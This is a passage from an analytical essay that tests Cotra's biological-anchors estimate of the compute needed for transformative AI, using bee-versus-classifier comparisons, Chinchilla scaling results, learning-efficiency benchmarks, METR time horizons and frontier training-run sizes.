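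A mouse and a language model have almost no tasks in common, but bees and image-recognition networks can both sort pictures. Cotra's report claimed that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor (2021), then an intern at Open Philanthropy, tested that claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*

### The choice of task

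Shor compared bees and machines on few-shot image classification, in which a system labels new images after seeing a few labelled examples. A five-way one-shot task, for instance, has five categories and one example of each. Few-shot classification is a simple form of meta-learning, which Cotra thought a transformative system would probably need.

Many other tasks would make a poor test. A person uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to add two numbers, because brains did not evolve to do arithmetic and do it inefficiently. That comparison doesn't help estimate the compute needed for scientific research. A task that an animal did evolve for has the opposite problem, because the animal may be born knowing much of the answer. Shor thought that sorting photographs fell somewhere between the two, but admitted that the theoretical case for it was not very strong.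 Shor chose it mainly because biologists and computer scientists had both already studied it.

### Bees in a maze

The bee results come from a 2004 experiment at the Australian National University, where biologists trained honeybees to fly through three chambers. Each bee entered the second chamber through a hole in a sample picture. Through a transparent wall, it could then see four more pictures at the back of the third chamber. Each had a tube at its centre, and only the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The biologists counted the first tube a bee landed on as its choice. They shuffled the pictures every ten minutes so the bees could not rely on position. When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, which ruled out smell as a clue.

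The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. In training, the correct picture was identical to the sample at the entrance. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose it 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The harder test used four new pictures, so a bee that saw one landscape as the sample had to pick a different landscape. The bees again got about 60% right, although nobody had trained them to match by category. They could also learn to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they were not grouping pictures merely because they couldn't see the difference.

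The bees may have used simple cues. Every landscape had blue sky above a horizon, for example, and the round flowers were symmetrical. The bees scored no higher when the match was exact, which suggests that something other than categorization limited their performance. Shor blamed their eyesight, estimating that from the second chamber each picture looked about as sharp as a 20-by-20-pixel image.

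### A model to compare them with

Shor looked for a machine-learning test with similarly blurry images and chose CIFAR-FS, which has 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 100 categories. Models usually choose among five categories at a time on this test, while the bees had chosen among four, so Shor estimated that the bees' 60% would fall to 55% with five. Published models scored between about 70% and 90%, so Shor took the least accurate, which scored 72.8%.

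Lee, Maji and colleagues built this model in two parts (*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, 2019). A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers describing its features. A much simpler classifier then uses the features of the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. Only the classifier changes for each new task. The network learns beforehand, from tens of thousands of practice tasks, to produce features that make new categories easy to separate.

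Shor estimated the bee's computation from its roughly one million neurons and one billion synapses, using Carlsmith's values for human neurons. If each synapse carries 0.3 signals per second and each signal counts as 10 FLOP, the synapses use 3×10^9 FLOP per second. Determining when the neurons fire adds 10^10 FLOP per second. About a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the regions most involved in learning, so Shor counted a third of the total, or 4×10^9 FLOP per second. Shor guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose, which gives 2×10^10 FLOP per choice.

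Shor estimated the model's computation by scaling down a published figure for ResNet-18, a similar network with 18 layers, to account for the model's 12 layers and smaller images. This gave 2×10^7 FLOP per image, so the bee seemed to use about 1,000 times as much computation as the model, even though the model was more accurate.

### From a bee to a date

If a model can match a bee with a thousandth of the computation, a transformative model might need only a thousandth of the computation of a human brain, or about 10^12 FLOP per second. Cotra had assumed 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. When Shor put the lower estimate into Cotra's model and changed nothing else, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor thought the evidence was too uncertain for such a large change and suggested about 2045.

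Training compute falls by much more than model size, because a smaller model also needs less data. In the worked example with a one-second horizon, training took 6.5×10^30 FLOP. If the number of parameters falls in proportion to the computation per second, the smaller model takes only about 4×10^23 FLOP. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used more than a thousand times that much and did not produce TAI. If the thousandfold saving is right, the horizon would therefore have to be at least 20 minutes or so, even ignoring better algorithms, unless developers have been training on the wrong data or tasks. The bee study concerns only model size, so it can't be used to determine the horizon.

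A reader of Shor's post raised a different doubt, citing research in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. Brains may therefore perform far more computation than Carlsmith's central values imply. This affects Shor's method less than it seems to, because the method applies the same values to bees and people. If every neuron does ten times as much computation as Shor assumed, the bee uses 10,000 times as much as the model and a human brain performs 10^16 FLOP per second, but dividing 10^16 by 10,000 still gives 10^12. The errors cancel unless human neurons differ from those of bees, which they may well do, since the research concerned cortical neurons and bees have no cortex.

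### What else the bee was doing

The most important objection is that the model can only classify images, while the bee's brain also has to control flight, navigate and find food. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the study that a system trained for one task should be more efficient at it than an animal that evolved to do many. A bee also uses its eyes to judge depth and detect movement, which the model does not have to do. Shah also expected bees to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of images, such as stylized drawings. Another commenter remembered bees being bad at abstract shapes, but Shor thought Shah's point made sense and cited experiments in which bees classified such shapes well.

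Shah also argued that a bee may know the answer and still fly somewhere else. Suppose a bee chooses correctly 90% of the time when it is paying attention and lands at random when it isn't. It would score 60% if it paid attention on 54% of its visits. It should then be compared with the best models on CIFAR-FS instead of the worst. Two bees whose individual results the biologists published scored 76% and 85% on the newest set of pictures, so the average understates what some bees can do.

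Shah guessed that these considerations accounted for a factor of about 50, which reduces the gap from 1,000 to 20. He expected a transformative model to need some but not all of a human's breadth, so the saving on TAI should be smaller than on a narrow task like this one. With a factor of 20, he put the median at about 2045, the same year as Shor's cautious estimate.

Carlsmith had faced the same problem with human vision and assumed that recognizing images takes between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex. Applied to the bee's mushroom bodies, that range would reduce the gap to a factor of between 3 and 100. *Estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition*, an online essay, also compared vision models with human visual cortex and scaled the result up to a whole brain. Its estimate was well below Cotra's, but the essay acknowledges that the visual cortex does much more than recognize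 still images. The estimate may therefore be low for the same reason that the bee appears inefficient.

Newer research suggests that simple visual tasks may need only a small part of a bee's brain. *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, published in 2025, simulates a bee that scans a pattern in five overlapping snapshots. Signals pass from 5,625 light receptors through layers of 625 and 250 neurons to 50 neurons in the lobula, the last stage of visual processing before the mushroom bodies. When the simulated bee scanned the lower half of each pattern, as real bees tend to do, it distinguished a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96% of the time. When it stayed still, its accuracy fell to about 60%. With 36 lobula neurons, it still did better than chance on patterns and human faces.

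The simulation has about 6,500 cells up to the lobula, while Shor counted more than 300,000 real neurons in the mushroom bodies toward the task. If the maze needed only a few percent of those neurons, the thousandfold gap would shrink to a factor of a few dozen, close to Shah's guess. But the simulation chose between two patterns, which is easier than sorting photographs into four categories. It also failed to learn patterns defined by how lines are arranged across four quadrants, which real bees can learn. The agreement with Shah's guess is therefore suggestive at best.

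The simulation also casts doubt on Shor's explanation for the bees' modest scores. It could not distinguish the patterns from more than ten centimetres away, and bumblebees in related experiments flew close to a pattern to scan it before choosing. If the honeybees in the maze did the same, they saw the pictures more sharply than Shor assumed. A fair comparison would then use a network that processes larger images, which would take more computation and narrow the gap.

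### Counting the model's computation again

Shor's figure for the network was about fifty times too low. Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues (2024), in *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, report that a 12-layer network of this type performs 525 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, per 32-by-32 image. That is about 10^9 FLOP, and adding up the layers that Lee and colleagues describe gives almost exactly the same total. Shor had warned that a direct count would probably be more accurate than scaling from ResNet-18. The 12-layer network has fewer layers than ResNet-18, but they are much wider, and it has more parameters in total (12.4 million, according to *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning*, 2022).

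With the corrected figure, the bee uses only about 20 times as much computation as the model, without adjusting for the other things its brain does. But the model is also much more accurate than the bees. *Generalized Adaptation for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) lists a far smaller network that scored 55.5% on the same test, close to the bees' estimated 55%. Based on its layers, this network uses about 3×10^7 FLOP per image, which brings the ratio back to about 700.

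| Network | Accuracy | FLOP per image | Bee's computation divided by network's | After Shah's factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, Shor's estimate | 72.8% | 2×10^7 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 12 layers, direct count | 72.8% | 10^9 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Small network | 55.5% | 3×10^7 | 700 | 14 |

Shor chose a network that performed too well for a fair comparison and underestimated the computation needed to run it, but these two main errors nearly cancelled out. The small network is the better comparison if 55% reflects bees' real ability. If the bees were distracted or could barely see the pictures, the larger network may be closer. After Shah's adjustment, the two direct counts imply that a model needs between one-fourteenth and two and a half times the animal's computation. Either figure would be much closer to Cotra's assumption than Shor's headline number is.

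Networks of similar accuracy can differ several-fold in the computation they use. On a related test, Wibowo and colleagues came within about two percentage points of the 12-layer network's accuracy with less than a third of the computation. A reader of Shor's post said in 2021 that engineers could cut the computation such networks use at least tenfold with little loss. Comparing animal brains with the most efficient network available would therefore favour machines more than comparing them with a typical network.

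All of these figures describe the computation needed to run a model, and another reader objected that most of the computation goes into training it. Lee and colleagues used at least 60,000 practice tasks with at least 35 images each, or about two million images. If a training step takes three times as much computation as running the network, training took at least 6×10^15 FLOP. A bee's whole brain performs that much in five or six days, about half the length of the maze experiment. The model's advantage therefore largely disappears if one compares its training with a bee's lifetime learning.

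Shor thought this would be the wrong comparison. On Shor's view, evolution corresponds to training, while a bee's learning in the maze corresponds to what a trained model does when shown a few examples. That seems reasonable for an animal born with a working visual system, and it matches Cotra's use of brain estimates to set the size of the finished model. It also means that the bee study doesn't test how much data such a model needs.

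### How large a gap would have counted against the framework

Shor read a thousandfold gap as modest support for biological anchors because the estimates were uncertain. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the bee estimate also relied on guesses about which neurons were involved and how long a choice took. Shor wrote that a much larger gap would have made such comparisons far more suspect. A much larger gap was possible, since the gap for arithmetic is a few quadrillion. But Shor did not say in advance how large a gap would be too large, which makes it easy to count almost any result as support.

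Invented numbers can illustrate where the line might fall. Suppose the framework predicts that a model needs ten times as much computation as the animal, as Cotra assumed for people, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Suppose also that a rival view treats brains as no guide at all, so its central estimate is no gap, with a standard deviation of six orders of magnitude.

| Bee's computation divided by model's | Likelihood ratio |
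|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 in favour of the framework |
| 20 | 1.6 in favour |
| 1,000 | 2.2 against |
| 1,000,000 | about 90 against |

On these assumptions, Shor's original result counts slightly against the framework, because it misses Cotra's prediction by a factor of 10,000. If the framework had predicted equal computation, the same result would be almost neutral, with a ratio of 1.1. The direct counts with Shah's adjustment favour the framework by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.9. A millionfold gap would have been strong evidence against the framework, so the comparison did test it, though it could have weakened the framework much more than it could have supported it.

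The test is also limited to tasks that models can already do. Nobody can calculate a ratio for a task that bees can do and no existing network can, so the comparison leaves out the cases where animals have the greatest advantage. As a broader test, one reader of Shor's post proposed combining existing algorithms in a drone to see how much of a bee's behaviour it could reproduce. Karnofsky agreed that the thousandfold figure could mean Cotra's estimates were too high, but noted that bees arguably perform a wider range of tasks than the systems in the comparison.

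## Experiments on scaling and learning efficiency

The bee study did not test two parts of the compute requirement, namely how much data a transformative model would need and how long each data point would have to be. Since 2020, researchers have gathered evidence on both by training models and measuring what they learn.

### How much data a brain-sized model needs

Cotra assumed that the amount of data needed to train a model grows as P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. She took this exponent largely from experiments at OpenAI, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

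A model with too many parameters for its data overfits: it memorizes its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues found that data must grow roughly as P^0.74 to avoid this, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text. A developer with a fixed compute budget must also trade model size against the amount of training text. They recommended putting most of any extra compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the budget would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is close to the 0.74 for avoiding overfitting and well above the 0.37 or so that the budget advice implies.

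Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave developers very different advice, which was to increase model size and training text at nearly the same rate. They trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of several sizes on the same compute budget to find the size with the lowest loss. Across nine budgets, the best size and the best amount of text each grew about 3.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

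DeepMind then tested the result at a larger scale. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used about the same compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and results are best when it reaches its lowest point just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. Most of their models were also much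 smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

The Chinchilla result works out at about 20 tokens per parameter, while Cotra's formula asks for fewer tokens per parameter as models grow.

| Parameters | Data points, Cotra's formula | Data points, 20 per parameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 billion | 9×10^10 | 9×10^10 | 1 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 1.7×10^12 | 3.5×10^12 | 2 |
| 10 trillion | 4.3×10^13 | 2×10^14 | 5 |
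| 300 trillion (Cotra's central value) | 6.5×10^14 | 6×10^15 | 9 |

For a model of GPT-3's size, Cotra's formula already called for more than five times as much text as OpenAI had used. She had therefore avoided most of the data shortfall that the Chinchilla study found in other people's models.

At her central value, the shortfall is about ninefold, or 3.2 doublings of effective compute. This delays the worked example by about 2.7 years at Cotra's growth rates, or 1.3 years if algorithms improve threefold a year. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, made a similar calculation in a discussion that nostalgebraist (2022) opened with *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. He wrote that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than those of 2022, they need ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, which delays them by a few years.

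The ninefold figure is uncertain because a model with 300 trillion parameters is about 19,000 times larger than the largest in the DeepMind experiments, and over that range a small difference in the exponent can change the result a lot. One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used implies that data grows as P^1.17, which would raise the figure by another factor of four. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that several other groups also found roughly equal growth in parameters and data, but that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text.

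Research from 2026 has reopened the question of how fast training data should grow with model size. *Skaling* (2026) analyses a set of training runs called Farseer and finds that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows. Its exponents imply that data grows as about P^0.75 to P^0.8, almost exactly what Cotra assumed, but the same method gives the opposite trend on a different set of runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also analyses the Farseer runs, but finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla study, so data grows in proportion to P. Because the two papers disagree about the same runs, an exponent of 1 is not settled for models the size of a brain.

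Cotra also used a range of exponents for how training data grows with model size. Nostalgebraist found that her report gave substantial probability to data growing in proportion to model size or faster. Her distribution had therefore already partly allowed for the Chinchilla result, so correcting the central value by the full factor of nine would overstate the change.

### Why the same result can bring TAI closer or push it back

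In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Hilton that the Chinchilla result should probably shorten timelines overall. He thought the effect Hilton had described was counteracted because developers had just learned to reach any given level of performance with less compute. Nostalgebraist agreed that the real date should probably be earlier, unless a shortage of data became a practical problem, but pointed out that Cotra's model gives a later one. The model sets the number of parameters by reference to the brain and estimates when someone will be able to afford to train a network that large. It doesn't account for how much better smaller networks become in the meantime.

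The correction multiplies the compute requirement by about nine if model size is held fixed. If performance is held fixed instead, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs implies that a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of Gopher's compute, a saving of two doublings, or 20 months in the worked example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also holds performance fixed when it measures the switch to the Chinchilla recipe. It divides the compute of a model built to the old recipe by the compute that the new recipe needs to reach the same loss, and counts the ratio as algorithmic progress.

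Cotra's compute requirement assumes 2020 methods, so a better training recipe discovered in 2022 counts as algorithmic progress. Hilton's correction applies to the requirement itself, because it concerns how much data a model of a given size can use well. The measured threefold yearly gain already includes the better recipe, so anyone who adopts that rate and also lowers the requirement because of Chinchilla counts the same improvement twice. Hilton doubted that the recipe amounted to several years of progress beyond what people should have expected.

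It is unclear why the size of the brain should determine the size of the model. A reader of Cotra's 2022 revision pointed out that an animal can't easily double its data, since it would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast. Brains may therefore have evolved to be much larger than would be ideal for a learner with unlimited data. A person has had about 10^9 seconds of experience by age 32, while the Chinchilla recipe would train a model with 300 trillion parameters on 6×10^15 data points. If each data point is equivalent to about one second of experience, the model would get six million times as much experience as the person.

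Under the Chinchilla recipe, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model with ten trillion parameters would need about a 900th of the compute of one with 300 trillion. If the smaller model could do the same work given plenty of data, the date in the worked example would move about eight years earlier, three times the difference that the disputed exponent makes.

Another reader replied that a small model trained for longer might match a large one's present skills but would still learn more slowly from new experience, and that fast learning is what matters for a transformative system. Kaplan and colleagues offer some support, since their larger models reached the same loss after fewer examples. On this view, the brain's size is a reasonable guide to model size because people are useful mainly for how quickly they learn. The argument about size then depends on whether AI systems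 can learn quickly, which was also the subject of Cotra's only clear near-term prediction.

### The prediction that cheap meta-learning would not appear

Cotra expected that training a model to learn long, unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do would not become cheap. Her 2020 report includes a price for one example, learning a new video game. She assumed a model somewhere between a bee and a mouse in size, performing 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, with about three billion parameters. Each data point would be an hour of play, because people need hours to become good at an unfamiliar game. Her formula then gives

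3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP per second × 6.5×10^10 data points ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

At Cotra's 2020 price of compute, that came to about $200 million. She thought this explained why nobody had done it, since a model that learns video games isn't worth that much. She also used the calculation as evidence against her own genome anchor. If training needed only one data point for each byte of a mouse's genome, the same skill would have cost a few million dollars, and somebody would probably have demonstrated it already.

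By this rough calculation, a system that learned new games as quickly as people do after far less than 2×10^25 FLOP of suitable training would contradict the estimate, but one that succeeded after a much larger run would not. Grok 4's training in 2025 used more than twenty times 2×10^25 FLOP, so the framework predicts that a company could by now afford to train such a system if it wanted one. As time passes, the prediction becomes more about what machines will need in order to learn new games than about whether they will learn them.

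In 2022 Cotra judged that her prediction had held, and named two results that would have counted against it. One was a model that trained on various video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours. The other was good performance on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The language result would show that ordinary training, without meta-learning, can be as efficient as human learning.

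Cotra also explained why two well-known achievements did not qualify. Language models can continue a pattern after seeing a few examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, but a bilingual person would understand that task at once, so the model has very little to learn. EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, seemed closer to qualifying. Cotra objected that it spent those hours learning things a person notices in 15 to 60 seconds, such as that the paddle moves left and right. A reader called the comparison unfair, because an adult has already spent decades watching objects move and collide.

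The absence of both results by 2022 only weakly supported her view. If her view implied a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them in the two years after her report, and a rival view on which efficient learning is easy implied a 40% chance, then the likelihood ratio from seeing neither is 90% to 60%, or 1.5 in her favour.

### Learning new games

Google DeepMind's AdA, released in January 2023, was an early partial success. The company trained it on an enormous range of computer-generated puzzles in three-dimensional worlds, and it could then adapt to new puzzles within minutes, about as quickly as people. This is meta-learning, and it came months after Cotra's revision. But the new puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, and each took minutes to work out, whereas Cotra had asked for hours of learning in a game the system had not seen.

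Commercial games are a poor test of how current language models learn, because a model that finishes a famous game may have trained on many guides to it. The ARC Prize Foundation built the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to avoid this problem. It consists of original turn-based games with no instructions, so a player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, which penalizes blind trial and error.

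When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. That result supports Cotra's expectation that language training would not automatically produce efficient learning. These systems had trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes and could write working software, yet they did badly at games that people learn in minutes. The score exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a system that takes many more moves than a person to finish a game gets little credit. It also covers only the models available that spring, and their successors are considerably more capable.

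A high score would not automatically refute her either. If a developer reached it by training on a huge number of practice games, that would be the compute-intensive meta-learning she described. A language model that reached it with almost no training on games would be much stronger evidence against her, because training on data points about a second long would have made it an efficient learner.

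### A lifetime of words

An adult who takes in 30,000 words a day will have taken in about 350 million by age 32. GPT-3 was trained on several hundred times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that language researchers started in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a child has encountered by early adolescence. It therefore allows less text than Cotra's test.

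The organizers reported that the winning designs in the first round of the competition outperformed models trained on trillions of words, which could be read as the result Cotra had asked for. But the competition mostly measures whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and how well it judges the meaning of sentences after further training on labelled examples. High scores on these tests do not show that a model has overcome Cotra's complaint about GPT-3, which was that it was less useful than a person in almost any language-based job.

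Many entrants also trained on the same text repeatedly, sometimes hundreds of times. Cotra's test, as worded, counts only distinct words, so it allows this, but people don't learn this way. The organizers have since limited the number of repetitions.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to think about how far repetition can go. It extends the Chinchilla formula to include D′ tokens that a developer derives from an original text of D tokens, by repeating or paraphrasing it:

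loss = E + A / N^α + B / (D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of parameters, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. It varies with model size and the number of derived tokens per original token. Under this formula, a developer with a fixed text cannot reduce the loss below some minimum, even with unlimited compute.

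BabyLM allows 100 million words of training text, or roughly 130 million tokens. Matching Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would take the equivalent of more than 10,000 useful new versions of every sentence. Extra compute can help a model learn more from a small text, but nobody has shown a gain that large. Cotra's prediction still held on the broader reading of "language tasks", and BabyLM shows that large language models didn't need most of their data to learn grammar.

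These results affect the compute requirement only through an argument about the effective horizon length, the subjective time a model must process to get one useful training signal. Cotra had expected slow learning to force developers to use meta-learning with long data points, but by 2022 she no longer thought that the first transformative systems had to learn efficiently. Evidence that models learn slowly can therefore confirm her prediction without showing that TAI needs a long horizon.

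### What reasoning models show about the horizon

Since 2024, developers have trained language models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts one token after another, with a horizon of about a second or less. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a whole problem, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and gets a reward if the final answer is right. A person takes a little over half an hour to read 10,000 tokens, so a single reward at the end of an attempt that long has a horizon in the range of Cotra's medium anchor.

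When reinforcement learning grades a 10,000-token attempt only as right or wrong, the grade carries at most one bit of information, while pre-training on the same number of tokens gives 10,000 separate corrections. If models had to learn everything from right-or-wrong grades, they would need an enormous amount of compute, which is the intuition behind long horizons.

In practice, most of the learning happens in pre-training. Cotra's report describes this as one of several views she had heard about how a mixture of horizons might average out. On that view, predicting text builds concepts that a model can apply to longer tasks after very little extra training. On a competing view, a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must consist of very long data points, which account for most of the training compute.

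The share of training compute that goes into long attempts, r, distinguishes the two views. If pre-training has a horizon of one second and there are far fewer long attempts than pre-training data points, the average horizon is about 1 / (1 − r) seconds.

| Share of compute spent on long attempts | Average horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 seconds |
| 50% | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 10 seconds |
| 99.9% | 17 minutes |

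Even a model that used half its compute for reinforcement learning would have an average horizon of two seconds. A developer would have to use about 99.9% of the compute for long attempts to reach the bottom of the medium anchor's range. On the competing view, if 1% of the data points had to last a month, the average horizon would be about seven hours, and nearly all the compute would go into those month-long data points.

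*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicts that progress on long tasks will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. This implies that reinforcement learning's share was not yet sizable when the essay appeared, so the average training horizon must still have been close to one second. Reasoning models had nevertheless already become much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors.

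The size of this benefit would have been surprising in 2020. An early commentator on Cotra's draft used a scaling law from models that were pre-trained on ordinary text and then trained to write code. The law implied that pre-training would reduce the compute needed for long-horizon training only about 17-fold, from ten million times the short-horizon amount to 600,000 times. The commentator warned that the law might not apply to TAI at all, and reasoning models suggest that it was far too pessimistic for tasks with checkable answers. Cotra had thought it more plausible that techniques such as chaining short steps of reasoning would reduce the horizon to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, but they seem to have worked sooner.

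There are two reasons for caution here. First, a program can check a proof or run code, but nobody can grade a business strategy or a research agenda so quickly. Second, it is unclear how long the gains will last. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) observed that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning that year without a very large jump in ability, and suggested that returns might diminish if developers kept applying it to the same pre-trained model. If returns do diminish, and if longer tasks need ever more reinforcement learning, its share of compute should climb towards 100%, and the average horizon would climb with it. People can watch for this well before TAI arrives.

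### What METR measures

METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do. The organization gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks. It fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

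| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of 14 and a half hours, then corrected a statistical mistake in March. Before the correction, it estimated that the model could do tasks of only about an hour at the higher standard of 80% success.

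*METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Redwood Research had expected time horizons to double about every 170 days from mid-2025, but from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 they doubled about every 76 days. The uncertainty is so wide that the low end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, would fit Redwood's forecast.

The newest models have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR (2026) acknowledged when it introduced the current set in January that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the newest models. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The current set therefore can't test either Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year or her later guess of more than 100 hours.

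METR also warns against drawing conclusions about jobs from a time horizon. Its tasks are clearly specified and a computer can grade them. The human times come from people who are new to each task, like freelancers or recent hires, and someone who already knew the project would be faster. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR expects their time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

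### Whether time horizons rule out the shortest anchor

In the 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's "seconds" anchor, because existing systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, and were about to reach tasks that take a day, but were not yet transformative. He also doubts that TAI needs a horizon of years, since most projects are shorter or can be divided into shorter parts.

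This confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the data points it learned from. Under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, a brain-sized model would become transformative after training on data points that last between a second and 17 minutes, which would take a median of 10^31 FLOP. That does not mean a system becomes transformative once it can do tasks lasting a few seconds. Nobody had trained a model on that scale when Alexander wrote. Even if algorithms had improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms.

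His conclusion would follow if a model could do only tasks about as long as its data points. A system that had to do month-long projects would then need month-long data points, and the short-horizon anchor would be hopeless. Cotra made a similar connection in 2020, when she noted that GPT-3 mostly succeeded at tasks that take a person less than a minute and thought this was consistent with its short training horizon.

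But METR's results count against the assumption. Models whose training data has an average horizon of about a second now complete tasks that take an expert many hours. METR also chooses tasks that don't trivially split into independent parts, such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, so its long tasks are not just collections of short ones. The evidence Alexander uses against the short-horizon anchor therefore mildly supports that anchor.

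This is only mild support because some of the training involved long attempts, which may matter more than their share of compute suggests. We can't resolve this from total compute. From GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. If every data point had to be as long as the task, that growth would have required 5,000 times as much compute for a model of fixed size. Effective compute grew by more than that, by a factor of roughly a million over a similar period.

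An experiment could test directly how the length of training problems affects a model's time horizon. A developer could train two copies of one pre-trained model with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute but giving one copy ten-minute problems and the other ten-hour problems, and then compare their time horizons on new tasks. If the copies did about equally well, skills learned on short problems would carry over to long ones, and Cotra's short-horizon anchor would deserve more weight. If only the copy trained on ten-hour problems could do ten-hour tasks, training would need more compute as tasks got longer, and the medium- and long-horizon anchors would become more plausible.

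## What frontier systems show about the compute requirement

Each large training run tests the compute requirement directly, because it either produces TAI or doesn't. By late 2026, the largest runs had come within range of Cotra's lowest anchors without producing TAI, which is evidence for a higher requirement. But the same systems had begun to do a good part of AI research, which suggests that TAI may need less compute than most of her anchors imply.

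### The largest known training runs

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, but developers have probably trained larger models since. One outside guess for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, is about 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's total compute supply. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest estimates up to August 2026 and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models may change.

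The anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing Grok 4 with them requires multiplying its compute by the gain from better algorithms between 2020 and 2025. The rate of improvement we assume affects the result far more than uncertainty about which training run was the largest.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain by 2025 | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | Compared with the lifetime median (10^28) | Compared with the short-horizon median (10^31) |
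|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needs halve every 2.5 years | 4-fold | 2×10^27 | a fifth | 1/5,000 |
| Threefold a year | 243-fold | 1.2×10^29 | 12 times | 1/80 |
| Threefold a year to 2023, then 16-fold | 6,900-fold | 3.5×10^30 | 350 times | a third |

At the rate in the original worked example, Grok 4 passed none of the medians, and frontier training has hardly tested the anchors yet. With threefold yearly gains, it passed only the lifetime median. The last row uses MIRI's lower estimate, which probably overstates progress towards new abilities, but even there Grok 4 fell short of the short-horizon median.

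Cotra caps algorithmic gains at a hundredfold for the lowest anchors. With that cap, Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to 5×10^28 FLOP, which is still above the median for the lifetime anchor.

### What a run without TAI removes

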